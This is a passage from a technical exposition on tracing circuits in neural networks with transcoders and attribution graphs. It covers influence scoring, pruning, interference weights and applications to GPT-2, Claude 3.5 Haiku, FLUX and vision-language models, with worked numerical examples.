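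$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert z(x)\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is a sparsity penalty on the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features but a less accurate copy of the block.

A transcoder is easier to trace through than the original MLP, even though it also contains a nonlinear function. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a similar method, explains that the transcoder applies its nonlinearity to each feature separately and that sparsity makes those features interpretable. A researcher tracing a chain of effects can therefore stop at a feature, interpret it and continue from there.

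### Splitting an effect into an activation and a fixed weight

A later feature $j$ reads the residual stream, which is a sum of earlier writes. With the normalisation fixed, its input is therefore a sum of separate contributions. An earlier feature $i$ at the same token writes $z_i d_i$, so it contributes

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The activation $z_i$ depends on the prompt, but the product $d_i \cdot e_j$ depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every prompt. Ge and colleagues call this property edge invariance.

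Feature $i$ can also act from an earlier token $s$ if an attention head carries its output to the current token $t$. With $A_{ts}$ as the attention weight, the contribution is

$$A_{ts}\,z_i\,(e_j^\top W_{OV}\,d_i)$$

Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, $d_i = (1, 2)$ and $e_j = (2, 0.5)$. The fixed weight at the same token is $1 \times 2 + 2 \times 0.5 = 3$. Suppose also that the head's OV matrix copies the second coordinate into the first and discards everything else, so it turns $(1, 2)$ into $(2, 0)$. The fixed weight through the head is then $2 \times 2 + 0 \times 0.5 = 4$.

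| Where feature $i$ is active | Activation of $i$ | Attention weight | Fixed weight | Contribution to $j$'s input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same token | 0.8 | – | 3 | 2.4 |
| Earlier token | 0.8 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Earlier token | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.32 |

If the bias and all other inputs to $j$ sum to −1, its activation in the three cases is 1.4, 0.6 and 0. Removing feature $i$ can change $j$'s activation by less than $i$'s contribution. In the first case, the activation falls by 1.4 rather than 2.4, because a ReLU's output cannot go below zero.

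The calculation also leaves out whatever lowered the attention weight from 0.5 to 0.1 in the last row. Dunefsky and colleagues treat attention patterns as given, so their method would miss how the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend. Ge and colleagues analyse attention in a second step, dividing each attention score among pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side.

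They applied this to GPT-2 small on a sentence that mentions "WebM" twice. At the second "Web", a feature that predicts single capital letters received 35.0% of its activation from an "M" feature in the first "WebM", mostly through an induction head. The head attended to that "M" because a query-side "Web" feature matched a key-side feature for tokens that follow "Web".

Dunefsky and colleagues build a chain by starting from one feature, keeping its strongest contributors and repeating the calculation for each one. The chain can end at tokens in the vocabulary, because the product of $e_j$ with a token's embedding measures how strongly that token directly activates the feature. For one feature in the first MLP block of GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Polish and similar surnames.

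These token scores can miss indirect causes, just as direct logit attribution misses indirect effects on the output. *Circuit Insights* (2025) gives an example from the prompt "The team completed all". The highest-scoring tokens for one layer-20 feature were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", but none of them activated it when the researchers ran them through the model. The feature instead responds to a layer-18 feature for the word "all", and the fixed weight connecting the two is extremely strong.

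### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Traceable connections would be of little use if transcoders had worse features or copied the model less accurately than SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues drew 50 random features each from a transcoder and an SAE trained on the same layer of Pythia-410M. They looked at the text that most activated each feature, without knowing which network the feature came from. They found a clear pattern for 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features, a difference too small to favour either. But 16 of the 38 interpretable SAE features seemed to respond to a single token whatever the context, compared with 6 of the 41 interpretable transcoder features.

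The accuracy of a transcoder or SAE can be measured by replacing an MLP block's output with its output and measuring the language model's loss. By this measure, transcoders matched or beat SAEs at equal sparsity in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. But the learning rate was chosen by testing transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found that plain transcoders could be less accurate. They also proposed the skip transcoder, which adds a linear term:

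$$f(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so no sparsity penalty is necessary. To test interpretability, a language model wrote an explanation of each feature and then used it to judge which passages would activate the feature. The results for Pythia-160M, with 32 active features per token, were:

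| Network | Correct judgements | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 70.2% | 1.10% |
| Transcoder | 78.7% | 1.23% |
| Skip transcoder | 80.9% | 0.73% |

In the larger Gemma 2 2B, loss increased by 1.60% with an SAE and 0.53% with a skip transcoder. The skip term is linear, so the connections between features remain fixed. But some of the effect of one feature on another now passes through $W_{\text{skip}}$, which has no intermediate features to interpret. Paulo and colleagues expected skip transcoders to help with circuit analysis but did not test this.

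*DifFRACT* (2026) reports a similar result in an image generator, where transcoders were about as good as SAEs, or modestly better, at three depths in both the image and text streams. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a transcoder for each MLP block to trace circuits in models that take both images and text.

### Blind case studies and the greater-than circuit

Researchers who already know what a feature does may notice only the connections that fit what they expect. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore tried to work out what randomly chosen features do from their connections, without reading the text that activated them.

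One of these features was in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small. On a prompt that strongly activated it, its main contributors were semicolon features at the current token, a year feature one token earlier, a surname feature before that and an opening-bracket feature further back. The researchers guessed that it responds to semicolons between citations in brackets. The passages that activated it most strongly did include citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

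Features in the first MLP block mostly respond to single tokens, so seeing which of them are active comes close to reading the prompt. The researchers used this information for the citation feature but did not allow it in six other case studies. They acknowledge that a more systematic test would give stronger evidence.

Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found that MLP block 10 of GPT-2 small is important for the year-completion task, where the second year has to be later than the first. Dunefsky and colleagues returned to this task, running all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and examining the block 10 features whose activations varied most. These features respond to years in a particular range and raise the logits of later ones. Their strongest inputs came through attention head 9.1 from features in the first MLP block that respond to two-digit numbers. This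 is unlikely to be a coincidence, because only 100 of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers. The number features are at the first year rather than at the last token, so they can affect the prediction only through later components, such as head 9.1 and block 10.

To compare features with neurons, the researchers kept only the most variable features or neurons in block 10 and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, the features preserved more of the model's preference for later years than the neurons did. Performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th feature, which raises the logits of all years about equally. Leaving out that feature prevented the drop, but they decided to do so only after seeing the result. Even the complete transcoder did not match the original block, so the circuit is a compact approximation of what block 10 does.

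### Features that write to many layers

Transcoders trained separately for each layer often find the same concept in many layers. In many models, the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and normalisation then shrinks the relative size of anything written earlier. The model has to keep amplifying information to keep it readable. Per-layer transcoders represent this as a chain of near-identical features, which lengthens the path without adding a new step of computation.

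In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues introduced the cross-layer transcoder to merge such chains. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

$$z^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,z^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output, $y^\ell$. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training covers all layers together and minimises

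$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\, z_i^{\ell}\big)$$

where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ joins all the decoder vectors of feature $i$, and $c$ is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature costs little more than a moderately active one. The penalty therefore acts mainly on how many features are active. In practice, some features write mostly to one or a few layers and others write to all the remaining ones, with most in between. A merged feature can also hide steps that the original model takes separately.

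Replacing every MLP block with its reconstruction produces a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues built one for an 18-layer research model. Their largest version, with 10 million features, gave the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of prompts. They had selected prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure does not apply to ordinary text, where many tokens are easier to predict. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5%, with 88 active features per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, a version with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%, with 235 active features per token.

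An error of 11.5% can still change half the predictions because errors accumulate across the replacement model's layers. A chain found this way is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, even when the two models give the same answer.

### Open tools

Cross-layer transcoders need many more decoder weights than per-layer ones and take a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and that training one with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version would take 3,844 hours.

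Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released *CLT-Forge*, a library that makes smaller versions practical outside large companies. They trained about a million features for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. Compressing the model's activations reduced their storage from about 20 terabytes to 4. The transcoders explained about 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs.

Researchers can also use existing transcoders. The *circuit-tracer* documentation lists cross-layer versions for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, but only per-layer versions for Qwen 3 models up to 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, offers a tool from the OpenMOSS group that also replaces attention layers and traces queries and keys, which addresses the effects on attention patterns that the other graphs leave out.

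### Weights that hold for every prompt, and interference

Since the weight between two features is fixed, it should be possible to map a model's connections once instead of tracing each prompt separately. For cross-layer features at the same token, the weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$ is

$$V_{ij} = \Big(\sum_{\ell=\ell_i}^{\ell_j - 1} d_i^{\,\ell}\Big) \cdot e_j$$

where $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$ are the layers at which the two features read, and $d_i^{\,\ell}$ is what feature $i$ writes to layer $\ell$.

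Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors must overlap, and this can produce sizable weights between unrelated features. If we add a feature $k$ with decoder vector $(1, 0)$ to the earlier two-coordinate example, its fixed weight to $j$ is 2, not much less than feature $i$'s 3. But if $k$ is active only in French text and $j$ only in computer code, this weight never affects anything. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes such connections as noise that comes from having to compress so many features into a small space.

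Ameisen and colleagues found many puzzling connections among the largest weights to a feature that promotes names of games. They reduced the problem by taking account of how often features are active together:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

This is the target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA). It is the fixed weight multiplied by the average activation of $i$, where tokens count more in the average if $j$ is strongly active on them. If feature $i$ has an activation of 0.8 whenever $j$ is active, its corrected weight is 2.4. Feature $k$ is never active with $j$, so its corrected weight is zero.

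Ranking by TWERA removed many of the unrelated connections to the game feature. But TWERA can rank a tiny weight highly if the two features it connects are often active together. It also misses inhibition, because a feature that reliably switches another off is rarely active at the same time as it.

Another option is to study a narrow task. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues considered only the features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems. Most of the fixed weights between these features were interpretable without correction. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 fed into features for sums ending in 5.

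*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* studies the problem in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Writing out all the fixed weights between its tokens, positions, transcoder features and logits gives about 331 million of them. The largest weight from the token "IN" directly to the logits promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

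The researchers measured how much each weight changes the model's output, and estimated whether removing sampled weights would raise or lower the loss. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so discarding small weights would not separate them. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model.

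Olah and colleagues think interference may be the main obstacle to describing a model's circuits independently of any prompt. They studied attribution graphs, which include only the features active on one prompt, primarily to avoid this interference.

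## Attribution graphs and the scoring of multi-step influence

The main nodes of an attribution graph are the prompt's tokens, the active transcoder features and the most likely next tokens. Each edge measures how much one node contributes to a later one. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find nodes that contribute indirectly, researchers score each node by its influence along all paths to the output.

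### Making the model linear on one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoders' reconstruction errors back into the replacement model so that it reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly on the chosen prompt. If an MLP block writes 5.0 in some direction and the transcoders reconstruct only 4.4, the adjusted model adds a constant 0.6, which an error node represents in the graph. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run, and call the result the local replacement model.

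The match holds only while nothing changes. If a researcher alters an early feature, the transcoders' true errors change, but the constant stays at 0.6. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges from it further away.

The only nonlinear steps left in the local replacement model are the features' own activation functions. Everything between one feature's output and another feature's input is linear, so the edge from feature $i$ to feature $j$ is

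$$E_{i \to j} = z_i \sum_{\ell=\ell_i}^{\ell_j-1} (d_i^{\,\ell})^\top J_\ell\, e_j$$

As before, $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $d_i^{\,\ell}$ is what it writes to layer $\ell$, and $e_j$ is the encoder vector of feature $j$. The matrix $J_\ell$ sums every linear route from that write to feature $j$'s input, along the residual stream or through the OV matrices of attention heads. The edge is therefore the source's activation multiplied by a linear weight. For a token embedding or an error node, the vector the node adds to the residual stream replaces the feature's write.

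The pre-activation of feature $j$, the input to its activation function, is the dot product of $e_j$ with the residual stream. The residual stream is a sum of earlier writes and every route to feature $j$ is linear, so the incoming edges add up to the pre-activation, apart from any constant bias.

Suppose a feature has incoming edges of 1.5, 0.9 and −0.4. Its pre-activation is their sum, 2.0, and if its threshold is 1.0, its activation is also 2.0. Removing the source of the 1.5 edge leaves a pre-activation of 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls from 2.0 to zero, a larger drop than the edge's value of 1.5.

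One backward pass from a node gives all its incoming edges, so the amount of computation grows with the number of active features. By default, *circuit-tracer* starts from the most likely next tokens, taking enough to cover 95% of the probability but no more than ten. It then traces at most 7,500 features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same limit and reports that computing a graph takes seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

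### Adding up all the paths

A feature's edge to a logit leaves out influence that passes through other features. To include this influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide each node's incoming edges by their total, so that they sum to 1. In the resulting matrix $A$, $A_{ts}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from node $s$.

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The matrix $A^2$ contains the summed strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, $A^3$ does the same for three-step paths, and so on. Adding these together gives the indirect influence matrix:

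$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

*SCAN* (2026), a method for editing a model's knowledge, derives a closed form for the total, assuming the norm of $A$ is below 1. In an attribution graph, the sum is finite whatever the norm, because edges only run forward through the layers and paths therefore have a maximum length.

Consider a graph with one token embedding, two features and one logit. Feature $f_1$ receives all its input from the embedding. Feature $f_2$ receives 0.8 of its input from $f_1$ and 0.2 from the embedding. The logit receives 0.7 from $f_2$, 0.1 from $f_1$ and 0.2 from the embedding. The influence of $f_1$ on the logit is its direct edge plus its path through $f_2$:

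$$0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.66$$

| Node | Direct edge to the logit | Two-step paths | Three-step paths | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_2$ | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| $f_1$ | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Embedding | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

$f_1$ is the least important node in the graph when ranked by its direct edge, but almost as important as $f_2$ when ranked by influence. The scores add up to more than 1 because a path counts toward every node on it, just as total effects overlap when one component acts through another. If the graph has several logits, a node's score is its average influence on them, weighted by their probabilities.

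The embedding scores 1.00 because every path in this example begins there. In a real graph, some paths begin at error nodes instead. The replacement score is the embeddings' share of the influence. In examples from the 18-layer research model, this score was 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 with per-layer ones.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) warns against reading a graph's replacement score as a measure of how well the replacement model performs. The score depends on reconstruction errors in a model that has those errors added back. Running the replacement model without these corrections is a separate test. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from five organisations, replicated the method on open models. They found that fine-tuning the transcoders together brought the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's but did not improve the replacement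 score.

The same matrices also give the path lengths. In the worked example, 20% of the embedding's influence takes one step, 24% takes two and 56% takes three, for an average of 2.36. Ameisen and colleagues report average path lengths of 2.3 with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path through seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph merged into features in the first layer. The per-layer graph also had Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in turn, which the cross-layer graph did not show. The number of steps between a feature and the output therefore depends partly on the transcoders, so it is weak evidence about how many steps the original model takes.

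### Pruning by influence

Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph in two stages, each with a threshold they chose by hand. They first rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones that account for about 80% of the total influence. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target node's influence, and keep the top-scoring edges that account for 98% of the total score. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

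In the worked example, the edge from $f_1$ to $f_2$ scores $0.8 \times 0.70 = 0.56$. The direct edge from $f_1$ to the logit scores 0.10, the lowest in the graph. Stricter pruning would remove this direct edge first and leave the chain through $f_2$ intact. Pruning features by their direct edges to the logit would have removed $f_1$.

The completeness score measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from nodes other than errors, counting pruned nodes as errors. For a prompt about the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group", different node thresholds gave the following graphs:

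| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning removes nodes that each have little influence, but a large group of them may matter together, as Vig and colleagues found with neurons in GPT-2 small. It also removes edges, so a feature's remaining incoming edges no longer add up to its pre-activation.

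Pruning a graph with a single threshold can also remove most of the features from one part of a model. The image generator studied in *DifFRACT* processes text and image tokens in separate streams, and the researchers prune each one on its own so that features in one don't crowd out those in the other.

Besides pruning, a stronger sparsity penalty during training can also produce a small graph. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two approaches on GPT-2. For a given final size, they got the best graphs by using transcoders with roughly five to ten times as many active features as they ultimately wanted, then pruning.

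### How "Analytics" contributes to an acronym

The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues group features with similar roles into supernodes to make the graph readable. For example, they group three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, because all that matters here is that the word begins with D.

The graph has three main paths, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that promote its first letter in the right position. The features for "Analytics" feed into a "say _A" feature, where the underscore stands for any letter. That feature contributes to "say DA_" features, then through them to "say DAG" features and the logit. The word features also have direct edges to the logit through attention heads, but "Analytics" acts mostly through the "say" features,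 which are in layer 13 and later.

Researchers looking only at direct edges would see the "say DAG" features and could easily miss that the A came from "Analytics". The influence score for "Analytics" includes its effect through the whole chain.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the chain by reversing the sign of the activations in one supernode at a time and measuring the others. Reversing the features for a word reduced the activation of the features for its letter, and reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" reduced the activation of "say DA_". Reversing "say _A" had only a minor effect on the logit, although it lies on the path. That supernode contains one feature, while "say D_" contains six, and it acts on the logit through "say DA_". Setting it to −5 times its original activation did have an effect.

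The result also depends on which layers researchers intervene in. In these experiments, they hold the MLP outputs fixed over a range of layers, including the altered feature's contribution, and recompute only what comes after that range. If the range includes the "say" features, those features can't respond to the change, and the effect of "Analytics" on the logit shrinks.

"National" has almost no influence in this graph. The prompt already supplies the N, but Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly by changing where attention heads attend. The graph is computed with attention patterns held fixed, so a low score does not rule this out.

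Direct and indirect routes to the output often coexist. Lindsey and colleagues found that, on the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma 2 2B first activates features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin". The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so removing the Texas features may not remove all of Dallas's contribution to the answer.

### What absolute values hide

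A contribution of −3 counts the same as one of +3 in an influence score. In a graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", basketball features have positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to the "football" logit. Researchers cannot tell from the influence score which logit these features promote, so they have to look at the signed edges.

Absolute values can also make a component look important when its effects cancel. Suppose feature $g$ is the only input to features $p$ and $q$, which are the only inputs to a logit. Feature $p$ adds 2 to the logit and $q$ subtracts 2. Each supplies half of the logit's absolute input, so the influence of $g$ is $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, the highest possible score. But removing $g$ leaves the logit unchanged, because the two contributions it removes sum to zero.

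Ordinary ablation has the opposite problem, because it would give $g$ a total effect of zero and miss it. A high influence score with a small ablation effect suggests paths with opposing effects, self-repair or an error in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero instead of taking absolute values. With that change, $g$ would still score 1 in this example, because only the path through $p$ would remain, and $q$ would score zero.

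*DifFRACT* gives an example of a component that works by inhibition. In the graph of a feature for cats, the researchers found a text feature that responds to the word "dog" and has many negative edges. They suspected that it keeps cat features inactive when the prompt asks for a dog. They tested this on 36 generated images of dogs:

| Intervention | Images in which a cat appeared |
|---|---|
| Reverse the suppressor feature | 0 |
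| Strongly reverse the dog features | 1 |
| Reverse the dog features less strongly, and the suppressor too | 13 |

Inhibition has the largest effect here when the dog features are also weakened, and testing the suppressor alone would not show this. But the interventions also differed in strength between conditions, so the experiment does not isolate the suppressor's contribution.

### Features that are missing because they are inactive

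A graph of active features cannot show a feature that another feature has switched off, even though that suppression may decide the output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress a group of "can't answer" features. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive, but by default the graph has no nodes for them.

Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they already suspect it matters. To find candidates, Ameisen and colleagues compare two prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about the invented Michael Batkin, and examine features active on either. They also propose ablating active features to see which inactive ones become active. This would also help researchers study self-repair, because a backup feature that activates only after an ablation is absent from the graph of the intact run.

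Once researchers have found a candidate, it helps to trace its pre-activation rather than its activation. *DifFRACT* points out that an inactive feature's pre-activation is still the sum of its inputs. If positive edges contribute 3 and negative edges contribute −5, the pre-activation is −2 and the feature is inactive. The negative edges show which inputs keep it inactive.

Lindsey and colleagues describe attribution graphs as execution traces, which can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds any two numbers. A graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" contained a feature that responds only when the first year ends in a number close to 11. A graph for a different year would have to contain different features, so one graph cannot establish which chain the model uses for the task as a whole.

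### Does influence predict the effect of an ablation?

Ameisen and colleagues tested the scores on 20 prompts by ablating every feature in turn and measuring how much the model's predictions changed, using KL divergence. Influence on the logits, which counts multi-step paths as well as direct ones, correlated best with these effects. The feature's direct edge to the logits came second, and the size of its activation came last.

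They also tested influence between pairs of features. For each source feature, they compared its influence on later features with how much ablating it changed those features' activations. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72. Few pairs had high influence but no ablation effect, or the reverse.

This supports using influence to choose which features to test, but the result has several limits. The experiments froze attention patterns, so neither the scores nor the measured effects included changes in where heads attend. The comparison used absolute changes, so it did not test whether a feature promoted or inhibited another. The ablations altered a feature's writes only in the layer where it reads and the next two, a range the researchers call arbitrary.

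Ablations are also more likely to agree with the graph for some pairs of features than for others. With attention frozen, an ablation removes the same vectors that determine the edge, so a direct effect between two features is almost certain to match the graph. Testing whether the effect continues through a third feature is more informative. A single correlation over all pairs does not measure how well influence predicts those longer chains. In other experiments, Ameisen and colleagues found that the local replacement model becomes less accurate over several layers.

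### Extensions to image generators

*DifFRACT* applies attribution graphs to FLUX.1 [schnell], which generates an image by removing noise in four steps. Each graph explains the pre-activation of one feature at one step, rather than the finished image. A graph for an image feature can have more than 10,000 nodes before the researchers combine positions, so they trace only the most influential ones, using up to 1,000 backward passes. This takes about 40 minutes on an H100.

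When transcoders replaced 32 MLP blocks, the final image representations had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the originals. The local replacement model, which adds the transcoders' errors back and freezes attention and normalisation at a single step, came closer, with an average similarity between 0.985 and 1.0 depending on the step.

The following table divides up the pre-activation of the target feature, without its constant part, for 86 graphs after pruning:

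| Source | Text features as targets | Image features as targets |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier features | 84.1% | 46.1% |
| Error nodes | 3.5% | 30.1% |
| Input embeddings | 5.9% | 11.9% |
| Removed by thresholds and pruning | 6.5% | 11.9% |

The graphs explain text features well but leave much of the input to image features untraced. Part of the error comes from features that the researchers found but did not trace further, and the rest comes from the transcoders.

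For 30 of these targets or similar ones, the researchers compared the influence between pairs of features with the effect of ablating one feature in each pair in the original model. The Spearman correlation was 0.66 with a limit of 500 backward passes and 0.69 with a limit of 1,500, close to the 0.72 for language models. The higher limit improved the correlation only slightly but doubled the size of the graph.

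The researchers also used the graphs to find features that they would have missed by looking at activations on the relevant word. For "a baseball bat on a table", they traced a feature for the bat and identified influential context features that respond to words such as "glove" and "batter". They then reversed each group of features across 48 images. Reversing the context features left an object of the right shape that no longer looked like a baseball bat in 87.5% of images, compared with 27.1% for the features that respond to the bat itself. Reversing the bat features replaced or removed the object in 45.8%, compared with 6.3% for the context features. The context features probably also affect the image through routes other than the bat features, since the two interventions should otherwise have had more similar results.

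A comparison on colours gives a more modest view of what the graph adds. FLUX tends to draw a stop sign red even when the prompt asks for a white one. The researchers suppressed a red feature together with three others, choosing the three in different ways:

| How the other three were chosen | Requested colour appeared | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Strongest activation on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
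| Often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| From the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The difference between 82.1% and 76.7% was not statistically significant. In this test, the graph's main advantage over counting which features are active together was that it damaged fewer objects.

### Extensions to models that read images

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applies the method to Gemma 3 4B, which takes images and text. Tracing a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on an H100. In one graph for a picture of Mars, features for the planet's appearance fed into a feature that combined its appearance with its name. Suppressing the Mars features and activating Earth features from another graph changed later features and the output to match Earth.

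The researchers ran these interventions in the model with transcoders in place of its MLP blocks, and judged the results by inspection. The experiments therefore show that the graph describes the replacement model, but provide less evidence that it describes the original. The researchers say the amount of manual work makes quantitative evaluation difficult.

Another attribution graph covers an error in which the model counted five fingers on a six-fingered hand. The graph contained a path from the image through features that link hands with the number five, but no feature for six. The graph alone doesn't show whether the model never represented the sixth finger or the transcoders had no feature for it.

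Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, trained new transcoders for the same model. These left 4.9% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, about the same as SAEs. The researchers used the transcoders to find the parts of an image that mattered most for a word in its caption. In their examples, removing these parts reduced the word's probability more than removing the parts found with SAEs.

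A control experiment paired images with questions that did not depend on them, such as "What is 20 + 30?". Removing the highest-scoring image parts then had almost no effect, and the graphs showed few connections from the image to the answer. This is evidence that the method doesn't find a visual explanation for every answer.

Damianos and colleagues also tried to detect hallucinations from the shape of the graph, using measures such as path length and the distance between connected tokens. On 100 hallucinated and 50 correct answers, their classifier scored 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Connected tokens were slightly closer together for hallucinated answers, averaging 64.5 positions apart compared with 69.6 for correct ones. The signal is weak and does not show that these differences cause hallucinations.

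Only four of 40,960 features responded to a single word, which the researchers take as evidence that few features have a single meaning. This test is strict, since a feature for one concept could respond to many words. Still, the result means a readable label for a node may describe only part of what the node represents.

In models that only classify images, replacing the MLP blocks is easier late in the network than early. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that ViT-B/32 stayed close to its original accuracy when transcoders replaced only late layers, but lost accuracy when they replaced every layer at every position. Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders performed similarly, so the shorter paths that cross-layer transcoders provide did not make the replacement noticeably more accurate.

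## Working out what an indirect contributor does

Patching results and influence scores show which components matter, but not what they do. Projecting an indirect contributor onto the vocabulary rarely helps, because later components read its output through their own weights. The directions they respond to need not resemble any token's direction, so the top tokens often have nothing in common.

It is more useful to ask what activates the component, which later components read its output, and how that output changes their behavior. Wang and colleagues describe the S-inhibition heads, for example, as attending to the repeated name and making the name movers attend to it less. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compare some neurons to biological motor neurons because these model neurons are better described by the action they cause than by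 the text they respond to.

The kind of change an indirect contributor makes depends on whether it acts through a later attention head's values, that head's queries and keys, or the final normalisation, which affects how confident the prediction is.

### The value route in an image model

CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021, turns images and captions into vectors in a shared space. It classifies an image by comparing the image's vector with those of captions such as "A photo of a dog". The image encoder is a transformer whose tokens are patches of the image plus an extra "class token", which provides the output.

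*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) studies the MLP neurons in CLIP's image encoder. The direct effects of the MLP layers hardly vary from image to image, so they reveal little about what the neurons do. Ablating a single neuron also reveals little, because many neurons encode the same concept. The paper instead calculates each neuron's second-order effect, which is its contribution to the output through the values of later attention heads.

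Suppose neuron $n$ in layer $l$ has activation $p_i$ on token $i$ and therefore adds $p_i w$ to the residual stream there. A later head $h$ in layer $l'$ gives token $i$ an attention weight of $a_i^{l',h}$ and carries that share of the neuron's write to the class token. Ignoring normalisation, the second-order effect on image $I$ is

$$\phi_n(I) = \sum_{l'>l}\sum_h\sum_i \big(p_i\,a_i^{l',h}\big)\big(P\,W_{OV}^{l',h}\,w\big)$$

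where $P$ maps the class token into the shared space. The first bracket depends on the image, while the second depends only on the weights. If the neuron has an activation of 2.0 on a patch with attention 0.3, and 1.0 on a patch with attention 0.1, it contributes 0.7 times that head's fixed vector.

The researchers tested this on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, by replacing the effects of all neurons in one layer with their averages. The results for layer 9 of a 12-layer model were:

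| What they replaced with its average | Accuracy afterwards | Variance along a single direction |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order effects only | 29.6% | 48.2% |
| Activations, with later layers recomputed | 52.3% | 11.0% |

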